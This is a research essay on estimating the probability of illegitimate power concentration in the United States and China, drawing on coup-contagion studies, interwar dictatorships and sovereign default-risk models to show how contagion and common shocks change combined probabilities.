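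The attempt in Niger is easier to explain without any foreign example. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, Ben Hammou, who elsewhere argues for contagion, traces it to grievances inside the army. Civilian and military casualties approached 2,000 in 2025, junior officers bore the burden of the war but had no influence over it, and the ruling general promoted men with personal ties to him. That general had come to power in a 2023 coup, so the dependence is between two events in the same country.

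### Rulers who take precautions

Powell (2023), in *revisiting coup contagion*, wrote that serious tests had found very little evidence that coups spread. But he and his colleagues also argued that the lack of a statistical effect does not prove there is no contagion. A coup in a neighboring country may encourage plotters but also alarm presidents, whose precautions can cancel out that encouragement.

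Several African leaders have made changes to their militaries after coups elsewhere on the continent. Within a day of the coup in Gabon in August 2023, President Paul Biya of neighbouring Cameroon announced a reshuffle of senior defence officials. On the day of the coup, Rwanda's Paul Kagame accepted the retirement of twelve generals and dozens of other officers. After soldiers removed Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017, Yoweri Museveni of Uganda raised his soldiers' pay. The Rwandan case is the weakest evidence of a reaction to a coup, since a government is unlikely to organise so many retirements in a few hours. Using data from many countries, Powell and Curtis Bell found that coup-related arrests increase after recent coup attempts in neighbouring states.

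Ben Hammou and Powell develop the argument in *Following the Free Officers* (forthcoming in International Studies Review; announced in Ben Hammou 2025), a study of the Egyptian soldiers who overthrew their king in 1952. Groups modelled on the Egyptians took power in Iraq in 1958, Yemen in 1962, and Libya and Sudan in 1969. Ben Hammou and Powell argue that the imitators were waiting to see whether a coup would benefit its leaders, and that the benefits became visible only once Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a regional hero after the Suez Crisis of 1956. In the meantime, Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered similar plots, and the United States and Britain helped friendly monarchies protect themselves.

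This case is good evidence that coups can spread, since officers who adopt a foreign movement's model are clearly influenced by events abroad. But scholars study the Free Officers because others imitated them, so the case is poor evidence of how often coups spread. Powell and Ben Hammou also say that statistical tests usually cover no more than three years after a coup and so miss slower copying. This is a fair criticism of many tests, but Miller and colleagues used windows of up to ten years, long enough to include Iraq's coup.

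Miller and colleagues also checked whether precautions were hiding contagion. Rulers can try to prevent coups by splitting the army into rival organisations, so that plotters in one must fear the others. They did this more often after coups in their region, which supports Powell. But splitting the army did not predict fewer coup attempts, and the researchers still found no contagion when they looked only at countries that had left their forces unchanged. Arrests, reshuffles and pay rises might work better, but nobody has tested them in the same way.

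For estimates of the risk to several states, the net change in hazard matters more than the hidden part of the effect. If plotters' encouragement would triple the hazard of a coup and a ruler's precautions would cut it to a third, the hazard stays the same. Precautions can also be dangerous themselves. In China, a leader who responded to a coup abroad by purging every possible rival might become safer from his generals but also impossible for anyone to remove, which would itself be an illegitimate concentration of power.

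### Why contagion leaves the at-least-one probability unchanged

Contagion needs a first event to start from. This simple fact has a useful mathematical consequence. Call a state's hazard in the period before any listed state has suffered the event its first-event hazard, and write h₁(t) for the United States and h₂(t) for China. As long as neither has suffered the event, the chance that both get through a short interval of length d is about 1 − (h₁(t) + h₂(t)) × d. Multiplying over all the intervals in the window, as for a single state, gives the chance that neither ever suffers it. With H₁ and H₂ as the two hazards added up over the window, this leaves

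P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−(H₁ + H₂))

The formula leaves out what happens after the first event, because by then at least one state has already suffered one. Contagion can therefore make a second event almost certain or almost impossible without changing this probability. The same reasoning holds for any number of states. The formula assumes that no common shock hits two states at once, since adding the hazards would count that shock twice. It also assumes that the hazards are known. If they depend on a shared uncertainty, a forecaster has to apply the formula to each possibility and average the resulting probabilities.

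Take the earlier 10% and 20% as the risks without contagion, which means cumulative first-event hazards of 0.105 for the United States and 0.223 for China, spread evenly over the window. The at-least-one probability is 28%, as before. Now suppose that an event in either country triples the hazard in the other for the rest of the window. The United States can escape in two ways. Either neither country suffers the event, which has a probability of 0.72, or China suffers it at some moment s and the United States then gets through the remaining time at three times its original hazard. Measuring time as a fraction of the window, with a = 0.105 and b = 0.223, the second probability is

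∫₀¹ b × exp(−(a + b)s) × exp(−3a(1 − s)) ds ≈ 0.162

The first exponential is the chance that both countries reach moment s unharmed, b is China's hazard at that moment, and the second exponential is the chance that the United States gets through the remaining time unharmed. The United States therefore has about an 88.2% chance of escaping, so its national probability is 11.8%. The same calculation for China gives 21.6%.

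Both national probabilities have risen, but the chance of at least one event is still 28%, because the whole increase comes from cases in which an event in one country follows an event in the other. A forecaster who treated the new national probabilities as independent would get 1 − 0.882 × 0.784, or 30.9%, by counting some of these second events as if they could happen first.

| Hazard in the other country after a first event | US national probability | China national probability | Both probability | At-least-one probability | Independence formula applied to the national probabilities |
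|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 9.5% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 28% | 27.2% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 20% | 2% | 28% | 28% |
| Three times as high | 11.8% | 21.6% | 5.4% | 28% | 30.9% |
| Ten times as high | 16.6% | 24.6% | 13.2% | 28% | 37.1% |

In the top row, rulers successfully protect themselves in response to a foreign seizure of power. In the bottom row, the chance that both countries suffer the event is more than six times what it would be without contagion. Contagion therefore matters a great deal to someone worried mainly about losing both leading AI states, even though it does not affect the 28%.

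The correct calculation depends on whether a published estimate includes the chance that a seizure of power in one country leads to one in the other. Davidson built his 10% for the United States from steps inside the country and did not mention a seizure of power in China as a cause. His figure is therefore closer to a first-event probability, and combining it with a 20% first-event probability for China gives a 28% chance of at least one seizure, whether or not coups spread. If the 10% and 20% instead already include the chance of one country following the other at a tripled hazard, the first-event hazards must be lower, at about 0.089 and 0.207, and the chance of at least one seizure is 25.6%. The two readings differ by 2.4 percentage points, and few forecasters say which one they intend.

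### Contagion that arrives before the first event

If contagion reaches a listed state before any listed state has suffered the event, it can still raise or lower the probability that at least one will. This can happen in two ways.

Contagion can come from a state that is not on the list. If a seizure of power in Russia, for example, raised the hazards in the United States and China by a tenth from the start of the window, the sum of the two hazards would rise from 0.328 to about 0.361 and the at-least-one probability from 28% to 30.3%. A sensible estimate of today's hazards already reflects any influence of the African coups that have already happened, so forecasters would need to add something only for a future event large enough to change how officers or presidents elsewhere see their chances. Adding such a state to the list removes this problem, but it changes the question because an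 event in that state then counts towards the total.

The other source is a failed attempt in a listed state. A failed attempt does not count as an event, so the first event could still come later in the window, but people in the other country can react to the attempt. Suppose someone in the United States tries to seize power halfway through the window and fails, and the American hazard stays the same. If the attempt doubled China's hazard from then on, the chance of at least one event over the window would be 35.6%. If it instead scared Chinese officials into improving safeguards, and this halved China's hazard, the chance would be 23.9%.

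The evidence suggests that failed coups are more likely to deter further attempts than to encourage them. Ben Hammou told ADF Magazine that others are less likely to follow when plotters fail and face harsh consequences. Miller and colleagues found no relationship between failed coups elsewhere in a region and later attempts. The arrests that Powell and Bell documented follow coup attempts in general, including failed ones. A failure that went unpunished might have a different effect, since it would suggest that plotters risk little by trying.

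### From coup-prone states to the United States and China

Most of the coups behind these findings took place in states with weak institutions and a history of military rule. Gassebner and colleagues found that past coups are one of the most robust predictors of new ones, and neither the United States nor China has had a series of recent coups, as Mali and Niger have. The study's other robust predictors include slow economic growth, political crises, purges, repression, insecure property rights and few democratic neighbours. Several of these describe China better than they describe the United States.

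National income and democracy failed the test, though Gassebner and colleagues warn that this shows only that their effect depends on what else is in the model, not that they are irrelevant. So the data do not support the claim that wealth alone makes a state safe. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh similarly says that coups are unlikely in many countries but that it is wrong to assume they can never happen in some. One of the few attempts in a leading power took place in the Soviet Union in 1991, when plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. Powell and Thyne count it as a failed coup.

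A larger gap is that Powell and Thyne's definition excludes self-coups and takeovers by company heads, so the million models built on their data provide no evidence on whether either spreads. These are the routes that Davidson worries about most. A president watching another leader seize extra powers needs to know different things than an officer planning to storm a palace does. The president needs to know how courts and legislatures react, what voters tolerate, and whether allies punish the leader. Evidence about the gradual spread of autocratic rule may therefore be more relevant than evidence about coups.

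The links between the United States and China also differ from those the early studies focused on. The two countries share no border, region, alliance or language, but they trade on a very large scale. Trade was the only link for which most of Miller and colleagues' estimates were positive, though only one in six of those was significant. The result is too weak to support a forecast, but it means the distance between the two countries is not a reason to rule out contagion.

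AI also weakens one of the main arguments against contagion. Miller and colleagues think officers learn little from foreign coups because they already know how to carry one out. But nobody yet knows how to seize a state with AI systems that replace soldiers and officials. The first group to succeed would show that it can be done, and perhaps how, and an imitator with comparable systems could follow in much less than the six years between the coups in Cairo and Baghdad. Rulers and legislatures elsewhere would also learn from the first seizure, but they might have little time to act on what they learned.

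## Dictatorship among the great powers between the world wars

Most coups since 1950 took place in weak states. The seven great powers that emerged from the First World War are the closest historical match to a short list of leading AI states. By the end of 1933, dictatorships ruled three of them, and military officers had ended party government in a fourth. France became a dictatorship in 1940.

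| Power | Accountable government | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Never gained | November 1917 to January 1918 | The Bolsheviks seized the capital, then dissolved the elected Constituent Assembly |
| Italy | Lost | October 1922 to 1926 | The king made Benito Mussolini prime minister as Fascist squads converged on Rome; Mussolini later banned the other parties |
| Japan | Partly gained, then lost in stages | May 1932 to 1940 | Naval officers murdered the prime minister, party leaders stopped heading cabinets, and the parties finally dissolved themselves |
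| Germany | Lost | January to March 1933 | The president made Adolf Hitler chancellor, and an intimidated parliament gave his cabinet the power to make laws |
| France | Kept until 1940 | July 1940 | After defeat by Germany, parliament voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain |
| Britain | Kept | | Parliament postponed elections during the war, but a revolt by its members ended Neville Chamberlain's premiership in 1940 |
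| United States | Kept | | Elections took place on schedule |

Powell and Thyne's dataset of coups would leave out most of these cases, because Lenin, Mussolini and Hitler all came from outside the state apparatus. Hitler was lawfully appointed and then carried out something close to a self-coup. Japan's path was closer to autocratisation, and a forecaster would struggle to name the year it happened.

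In the late 1920s Joseph Stalin replaced rule by the Soviet party leadership with personal rule, and in 1937 and 1938 he had much of the army's high command shot. If the event being considered in China is a move to entrenched personal rule, Stalin's rise is a closer precedent than the 1917 revolution.

### The Great Depression as a common shock

The usual explanation for this cluster of dictatorships is the economic slump that began in 1929, but the slump cannot explain Russia or Italy, whose dictatorships came first. For the others, *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) is the best test across countries. It uses 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 to test whether economic growth predicted the vote for far-right parties that wanted to replace the political system. Its Tobit model allows for the many elections in which such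 parties won no votes, and it compares each country with itself over time to remove lasting national differences.

Economic growth over the three years before an election had a reliable effect on the far right's vote share, even after controlling for urbanisation, electoral rules and the general climate of each period. Growth in the final year alone had no reliable effect. The three-year effect was modest: in countries where the far right already had votes, a fall of about 13 percentage points in growth went with a rise of 1.75 points in its share. Germany's three-year growth went from +18% in 1928 to −16% in 1932, which corresponds to a rise of 4.7 points under the model. The actual rise was 40 points, or 19 if two older nationalist parties are counted as far right throughout.

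The Depression therefore explains only part of even the German case. Rising extremism can also frighten investors and deepen a slump, so some of the causation may run the other way, though the result held when de Bromhead and colleagues used growth figures from a year earlier.

Evidence from within Germany is stronger on cause and effect. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) uses new data on bank branches and on which firms borrowed from which banks to compare places by their exposure, before the 1931 banking crisis, to the bank at its centre. The Nazi vote rose more in places that the bank's failure hit harder, and this effect was larger in cities with a history of antisemitism. All these places had the same national government, peace treaty and Nazi leadership, so those factors cannot account for the difference. But comparing places within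 Germany does not show how many votes the crisis added in the country as a whole, or what a similar failure would have done in France.

Vote share is also only an indirect measure of democratic breakdown. The Nazi share fell from 37% to 33% between the two elections of 1932, and President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor less than three months after the second. Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning (2015) study breakdown directly in *Economic crisis and democratic breakdown in the interwar years*. Most earlier comparative studies had found that economic crisis had no independent effect on breakdown. They applied event history analysis, which estimates the risk of an event over time, to 33 countries that were democratic at some point in the period, and found that crisis substantially raised the risk of breakdown in fragile democracies. Here too, the previous year's economic performance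 mattered less than the longer trend.

The timing in Japan fits the Depression explanation, since the slump ruined many farmers shortly before the murder of 1932. But de Bromhead and colleagues' sample covers Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, not Japan, which leaves Germany as the only great power whose breakdown their data can link to the Depression.

### Shifts in power between the leading states

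In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky proposes a different kind of common shock. He argues that regimes spread in waves after "hegemonic shocks", sudden rises and declines of great powers. A rising power can impose its system on others by force, or draw them towards it through trade and aid. Foreigners may also copy the system because the power's success suggests that it works. Gunitsky counts the Depression as one of these shocks because it discredited the American model while Nazi Germany's recovery gave fascism prestige.

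Gunitsky's article *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) reports that such shifts shaped the waves of democracy, fascism and communism independently of domestic conditions and of spread between neighbours. The evidence is thinnest for fascism. According to the article's supplement, *Robustness Checks*, the link between American power and democracy is estimated from about 7,000 observations, each of one country in one year, and stays statistically significant in most variations of the analysis. The link between German power and the retreat of democracy is estimated from about 520. That estimate is 1.4 times its standard error when based on yearly changes in German power, which is too weak to rule out chance, and 2.5 times when the changes are averaged over five years.

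In Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, a set of reviews of Gunitsky's book, Kyle Lascurettes points out that Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s, though he finds the evidence of Nazi prestige compelling. David Edelstein asks whether domestic change might cause a shift in power as well as follow from it. His question matters for a list of great powers because Germany's recovery came mostly after Hitler took office. The recovery therefore cannot explain why Germany became a dictatorship, but it can help explain what happened afterwards in smaller countries such as Estonia, Greece and Romania.

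Gunitsky's theory offers one explanation for the weakness of German democracy. He argues that the democracies' victory in 1918 pushed countries that lacked the conditions to sustain democracy into adopting it, which he calls democratic overstretch. One shock can therefore leave several states at higher risk of dictatorship years later, even in a calm period.

### Imitation of Mussolini and fear of communism

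Imitation of Mussolini is easy to document. *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* (Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup, 2016) reports that Hitler named him as a source for his strategy and ideology shortly before his failed putsch of 1923 and again at his trial. One week after the March on Rome, a founder of the Nazi Party announced that Germany already had its own Mussolini. In Poland, Marshal Józef Piłsudski rejected fascist ideology but expected, like Mussolini, to win by marching on the capital with little bloodshed. His coup of 1926 succeeded. Coups in Spain, Bulgaria, Albania, Greece and Yugoslavia between 1923 and 1929 also drew on the Italian example.

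Direct pressure from great powers mattered much less. Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup found the main exception in Austria, where Mussolini sent arms and money to a right-wing militia from 1928 and advised Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss, who closed parliament in March 1933. Elsewhere, local politicians followed the example of foreign dictators when it suited them.

Most of these imitators governed small states, however. Germany's imitation of Italy is the only clear case among the great powers, and Hitler's attempt to copy the March on Rome failed. He came to power a decade later by a different route, though with a party that had borrowed from the Fascists.

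In *Assault on Democracy*, Weyland (2021) argues that fear did more than admiration to spread dictatorship between the wars. The Russian Revolution inspired left-wing uprisings in many countries, which failed but left established politicians afraid of communism and doubtful that liberal democracy could defend itself. Fascism then frightened many of the same people. Weyland concludes that neither extreme spread widely, and that conservative authoritarians overthrew most of the democracies that fell, to keep both out. In Estonia, for example, Konstantin Päts, leader of the conservative agrarians, seized power in 1934 after a radical right-wing movement did unexpectedly well in elections.

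In Weyland's account, Germany was exceptional. Its conservative elites had enough influence to undermine democracy, but he thinks they had too little control to impose their own dictatorship and shut the Nazis out.

Weyland's argument implies that forecasters should look for takeovers that react against an earlier one, as well as those that copy it. After one group seizes power in one country, fear can make people elsewhere accept a takeover by that group's enemies. For example, someone who saw a company head seize one state might support a president who claimed emergency powers to prevent the same thing at home. Because the second takeover would look nothing like the first, researchers might not record it as contagion.

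As with coups, imitation or fear of the first seizure of power does not change the probability that at least one occurs among a fixed list of states. If a 1913 forecast included Russia, at least one seizure had occurred by 1917, whatever happened later in Italy and Germany.

### Rearmament and preparation for war

Rivalry between the powers could have raised each one's risk of dictatorship before any of them became one, which would be a case of strategic interdependence. Japan is the best example. In 1930 its government accepted naval limits in a treaty with Britain and the United States, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed it. In September 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to occupy the region without the cabinet's approval. The officers who murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi the following May held similar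 views. Under the constitution the armed forces answered to the emperor, so the cabinet had little power to discipline them. By 1938 a mobilisation law gave the government wide control over the economy for the war in China.

Germany and Italy, by contrast, became dictatorships first and rearmed heavily afterwards. Hitler's promise of rearmament helped win over the generals, but this was a domestic bargain, not a response to any recent build-up abroad. Britain, France and the United States also rearmed in the later 1930s, and none of them lost accountable government as a result.

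The First World War had a stronger influence on the rise of dictatorship than preparation for the next war did. In Russia, the government that replaced the tsar kept fighting, and the Bolsheviks gained support by promising peace. Among the countries de Bromhead and colleagues studied, the fascist vote share rose after 1929 by more than 8 percentage points in those that had lost the war, even excluding Germany, and by 2.5 points in the others.

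Rivalry also led democratic governments to tolerate dictators abroad. Britain supported Piłsudski after his coup because it hoped for a stable Poland that could resist the Soviet Union. Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup found no case in which Britain, France or the United States actively defended a smaller democracy under pressure.

France's case is the simplest form of dependence between two great powers, since Germany's dictator conquered France. The usual list of routes to dictatorship, which covers coups, self-coups and company takeovers, omits foreign conquest. A forecaster estimating a country's probability of dictatorship would have to decide whether to count a regime that a foreign army made possible.

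### Why the same shock toppled some powers and not others

The United States suffered a slump at least as deep as Germany's, yet its elections continued and its extremist parties stayed small. De Bromhead and colleagues found that growth had a large effect on the far-right vote in countries that had not been democracies before 1914, and little effect in countries that had. In the version of their model that estimates size, a history of democracy cancels about 86% of the effect. When they excluded Germany, it was the only national characteristic that still changed the effect of growth.

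Electoral rules also mattered. Where small parties could enter parliament easily, extremists already had seats when the slump came. The fascist vote rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points in countries where fascists sat in parliament beforehand and by 1.3 points elsewhere.

Parties in the older democracies also made different choices. Denmark's four main parties agreed on a package of economic and social reforms on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, and parliament later banned political uniforms. The Dutch parties grew more committed to democracy as the crisis deepened. *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown* (2018) adds that politicians in a crisis need a competent civil service to deliver relief quickly enough to save their reputations. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning's *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* concludes that the shocks of the period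 destroyed only new and fragile democracies.

This is partly reassuring about the United States. A long democratic history gave protection through voters who kept their loyalties, politicians who refused alliances with extremists, and officials who did their jobs. If AI allowed a small group to do without officials and soldiers, some of that protection would be lost. China has no long democratic history to protect it.

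### What seven cases can show

All four powers that lost or never gained accountable government before 1940 had little experience of it, and the three that kept it had the most. The chance of picking exactly those three at random from the seven is 1 in 35. That is suggestive, but satisfaction with the settlement after the First World War could also explain the split. Russia, Germany, Italy and Japan were all dissatisfied with it, while Britain, France and the United States had largely written it. Because both explanations divide the seven powers in the same way, these cases cannot show which is right. The samples of 28 and 33 countries can better separate the two, but most of those countries were small, and a small country influenced by its neighbours may be a poor guide to a great power.

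The hazard is equally uncertain. Russia had already fallen to dictatorship by the armistice of November 1918. Between then and the start of war in September 1939, the other six powers spent about 94 state-years at risk in total, and Italy, Japan and Germany fell. That is 3.2% per state per year. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 9.3%. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the three events as independent, and Mussolini's influence on Hitler suggests that they were not.

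### Averaging over calm and shock periods

Since 1950 the same six countries have had about 456 state-years without a clear event. The closest case was France in 1958, when an army revolt in Algeria brought Charles de Gaulle back to power, but voters could still remove him. Pooling the two periods gives 3 events in 550 state-years, or about 0.55% a year, which is a 5% risk for each state over ten years. That ten-year risk would be 27% using only the interwar rate and close to zero using only the record since 1950.

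The pooled rate is far too low for a decade like the 1930s and probably too high for one like the 1990s. *Why does Democratization Occur in Waves?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), finds the same unevenness worldwide, with democracy in retreat from 1920 to 1935 and again from 1945 to about 1970. Democracy did not collapse in any of the six during the second retreat, so a worldwide retreat does not always reach the leading powers.

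The same problem affects the running example. Suppose that one window in four contains a major shock, that a shock makes each state's risk five times as high, and that the 10% for the United States and the 20% for China are averages over windows with and without a shock. Suppose also that the two states' risks are independent within each kind of window.

| Kind of window | United States | China | Both | At least one |
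|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (three in four) | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Shock (one in four) | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 26.5% |

Assuming independence gives an estimate of 28%. For a forecaster who doesn't know whether a shock is coming, that is only 1.5 points too high. But it is less than half the true risk in a window with a shock, and nearly double the true risk in a calm one.

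The interwar evidence suggests that the fivefold increase may not apply to both countries. If the United States' democratic history kept its risk at 10% in every window while China's still varied between 10% and 50%, the average would be exactly 28%. A shock that changes only one country's risk creates no correlation between the two risks. The more the two countries differ in resilience, the less a shared shock matters for the independence formula.

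The main task is therefore to judge how likely a shock is in the coming window. Edelstein notes that such shocks are easy to identify in retrospect but hard to recognise as they happen. In the version of the example where both risks rise, every 10 percentage points added to the probability of a shock adds 4.8 points to the probability that at least one of the two outcomes occurs. If the probability of a shock rose from 25% to 50%, the probability of at least one outcome would rise from 26.5% to 38.5%.

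## Government default risk and the split between shared and national causes

Investors who lend to governments have much the same problem as someone forecasting dictatorships. Each government has its own chance of defaulting, and one crisis can cause several to default. But investors also trade contracts on each government's default, and they can estimate the risk each week from the prices.

### Reading a hazard from a price

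A credit default swap is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays the seller a yearly premium, known as the spread, and the seller makes good the loss if the borrower defaults. Suppose a default would wipe out a fraction w of the debt, and the borrower's hazard is h. In a short interval of length d, the buyer pays s × d, where s is the spread, and the seller expects to pay out h × d × w. The price is fair when the two are equal, which gives

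h = s / w

Ang and Longstaff (2012), in *Systemic Sovereign Credit Risk* (published in the Journal of Monetary Economics in 2013), studied credit default swaps on the US Treasury, ten US states and eleven euro-area countries. They assumed lenders would lose half their money in a default. California's five-year spread averaged 2.44% a year between May 2008 and January 2011, which implies a default hazard of about 0.049 a year. The Treasury's average of 0.39% implies about 0.008. Their full model, in which hazards change over time, put California at 0.053 and Greece at 0.120 at the end of that period. If those hazards had stayed constant for a year, the chance of default would have been 5.2% for California and 11.3% for Greece.

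The result depends on the assumed loss. When Greece defaulted in March 2012, swaps on its debt paid out 78.5%. At that loss, the same price would have implied a hazard more than a third lower. Sellers also tend to charge extra for a risk that strikes in a crisis, when they can least afford to pay, so a hazard inferred from a price is usually higher than the true one. Ang and Longstaff say that their hazards are not real-world probabilities, which they could not estimate because their data contained no defaults.

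### Contracts that pay on the first default

A first-to-default swap covers a basket of borrowers and pays out once, on whichever defaults first. Its price therefore reflects the probability that at least one of them defaults. Duffie (1998), in *First-to-Default Valuation*, proved that the hazard of the first default is the sum of the separate hazards if no two borrowers can default at the same moment. The running example's 28% relies on the same rule.

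According to GlobalCapital's *A Qualitative Look At Pricing First-To-Default Baskets*, the premium for a first-to-default basket ranges from the largest single premium among its members, when their defaults are perfectly correlated, to the sum of their premiums, when the defaults are uncorrelated.

Suppose a contract of this kind covered illegitimate power concentration in the United States and China for ten years and paid the full insured sum at the first event. With constant hazards, the fair premium would be 3.3% a year if the two risks were independent and 2.2% if every American event came with a Chinese one. The corresponding probabilities of at least one event over the ten years are 28% and 20%. Adding the two countries' premiums leads to 28%, rather than the 30% from adding their probabilities, because premiums, like hazards, are rates.

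A market price between 2.2% and 3.3% would show how closely linked traders thought the two risks were. Baskets of company debt made it possible to trade correlation, but *The price of default correlation* reported little consensus on how to measure or price it. Dealers still needed a model of why borrowers default together.

### One shock that hits both states

Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published the classic model of shared and separate risks in 1967. *Modelling cross-border systemic risk in the European banking sector* (2014) proposes it for bank distress in two countries, with both national and shared causes. For the United States and China, the model has three independent sources of risk: one American, one Chinese, and a common shock that causes both to fail.

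Write A₁ and A₂ for the cumulative hazards of the national causes and S for that of the common shock. Both states escape only if none of the three strikes, so their chances of escaping multiply:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−A₁) × exp(−A₂) × exp(−S) = 1 − exp(−(A₁ + A₂ + S))

Each state's total cumulative hazard includes the shock, so H₁ = A₁ + S and H₂ = A₂ + S. In terms of these totals,

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−(H₁ + H₂ − S))

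The independence formula uses H₁ + H₂, which counts the common shock twice. With n states it counts the shock n times, so the correct sum is lower by (n − 1) × S.

In the running example, the cumulative hazards are 0.105 for the United States and 0.223 for China. If a shared cause accounts for 0.05 of each, the combined hazard falls from 0.328 to 0.278, and the probability that at least one country is affected falls from 28% to 24.3%. The probability that both are affected rises from 2% to 5.7%.

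This correction applies only if the 10% and the 20% already include the common shock. A forecaster who builds each estimate from domestic steps, as Davidson did for the United States, could easily leave out a worldwide crisis. If both estimates omit the shared 0.05, adding it once gives a sum of 0.378 and an at-least-one probability of 31.5%. The national probabilities also rise, to 14.4% and 23.9%.

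| Shared cumulative hazard | At least one, if both estimates include it | Both, if both estimates include it | At least one, if both omit it | Both, if both omit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 2% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.025 | 26.2% | 3.8% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.05 | 24.3% | 5.7% | 31.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.105 | 20% | 10% | 35.2% | 11.8% |

The same shared hazard of 0.05 lowers the 28% by 3.7 points if the forecasters' figures already include a worldwide crisis, and raises it by 3.5 points if they don't. Asking the forecasters which they meant would settle the direction of the correction.

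A common shock matters more when more states are included. Adding three states with a 5% risk each raised the total risk from 28% to 38.3% under independence. If a common shock of 0.05 were part of every state's hazard, adding them would raise the total only from 24.3% to 24.6%, because nearly all of their risk would come from a shock they share with the United States and China.

"Correlation" can refer to the times at which the two events happen or to the events themselves. *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) gives the correlation between the times as S / (A₁ + A₂ + S), which is 0.18 in this example. The formula for the probability of both events uses the correlation between the events themselves, which is 0.31. Using 0.18 there would put the probability of at least one event at 25.8% instead of 24.3%.

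### Shocks that some states survive

The Marshall–Olkin model assumes that a shared shock brings down every state it hits, which is too strict. The United States kept its elections through the Great Depression. Duffie and Singleton (1999), in *Simulating Correlated Defaults*, give each borrower its own chance of failing when a joint event arrives. Suppose a worldwide crisis has a cumulative hazard of 0.10, and each state then has a 50% chance of falling, independent of the other. The crisis still adds 0.05 to each state's hazard, as before. But only one crisis in four topples both states, so assuming independence double-counts only 0.025 of hazard, and the probability that at least one state falls is 26.2%.

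Duffie and Singleton also object that two companies rarely default at the same moment, so the strict model can predict too many defaults in a single week. This matters little over a window of many years. A war could lead to a seizure of power within a month in one capital and two years later in the other, and both would fall inside the window.

### How much of the risk is shared

Ang and Longstaff used this more flexible model to split the default risk of governments. Each government's hazard has a national part and a systemic part, which is the hazard of a systemic shock multiplied by that government's sensitivity to it. They assumed that the US Treasury, and Germany in the euro area, would default only in a systemic shock. They estimated how much other governments' swap prices moved with those of the Treasury or Germany.

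Systemic risk made up about 12% of total default risk for the ten US states and about 31% for the ten euro-area countries other than Germany. Among those countries, the share ranged from 17% in Ireland to 53% in France. California's share was 37%, while New York had almost no systemic risk. A high share does not mean a high risk of default. Investors thought Ireland was far more likely to default than France, but mostly because of risks specific to Ireland.

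Ang and Longstaff had expected the opposite ranking, because American states share a federal budget as well as a currency. They concluded that systemic risk comes more from financial markets than from economic ties. In both regions, systemic risk fell in weeks when share prices rose.

Chen (2013), in *Comment on "Systemic Sovereign Credit Risk"*, compared economic ties among US states with those among euro-area countries. From 1991 to 2011, a one-point rise in US growth went with a 1.14-point rise in the average state's growth, while a one-point rise in German growth went with only a 0.58-point rise in the average euro-area country's growth. In his model, economic ties alone would give the states more systemic risk than the euro-area countries, so something else must explain the prices. He suggests that part of the explanation may be that banks in one euro-area country hold another's debt.

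Chen also questions the assumption about Germany. A euro-area crisis might send investors into German bonds and make Germany look safer, so the model would miss a shock that the other countries shared. The 31% measures how much of their risk moves with Germany's, which may differ from how much comes from common causes.

The national parts are correlated with each other. After Ang and Longstaff removed the systemic part, the remaining hazards of New York and New Jersey had a correlation of 0.98, and those of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain tended to change together. The 12% and 31% are therefore better read as the risk from region-wide shocks than as everything the governments have in common.

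These shares help us judge the size of the common shock in the running example. If 12% of the American hazard came from shocks that also toppled China, the probability that at least one country is toppled would be 27.1%. With a share of 31%, it would be 25.6%. The common shock of 0.05 used above is 47% of the American hazard, close to France's share, so the 24.3% figure reflects a fairly strong link.

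The data contain one direct comparison between the United States and China. Weekly changes in the price of insuring Chinese government debt were closely related to systemic risk in the euro area but only weakly related to systemic risk in the United States, with significance only at the 10% level. Systemic risk in the United States and the euro area had a correlation of 0.94, but Ang and Longstaff note that their period covers a financial crisis, when correlations tend to rise.

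### Do shared conditions explain why defaults cluster?

Banks' standard models assumed that companies default together only because of conditions lenders can observe, such as interest rates and share prices, and that given those conditions, each company defaults or survives independently. Das, Duffie and colleagues tested this assumption in *Common Failings* (2007) on 2,770 American non-financial companies, with 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. They used estimates of each company's default risk based on its distance from insolvency, its recent share return, the short-term interest rate and the recent stock market return.

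They then divided the period into stretches, each lasting until the hazards of all the companies added up to the same total. A stretch with a total of 8 should contain about 8 defaults. If the assumption holds, the number of defaults per stretch follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Across 58 such stretches the mean was 8.3, close to the expected 8, but the variance was 14.9, so defaults clustered more than the observed conditions could explain.

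An earlier study had put the total correlation between defaults at roughly 14% to 20%, but Das and colleagues had to add a correlation of only 1% to 4% to reproduce the bunching. This unexplained correlation could come from contagion, from a hidden factor that affects many companies, or from an observable factor missing from the hazards. Adding industrial production growth did not remove it.

Later researchers disagreed about why defaults cluster. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, used almost the same defaults with a different formula for the hazards and could no longer reject the assumption of conditional independence. Kramer and Löffler, in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, reached a similar result after changing how they estimated the hazards. But Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of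 default clustering*, found that observed and hidden factors together did not fully explain the clustering, and that contagion was also a significant cause.

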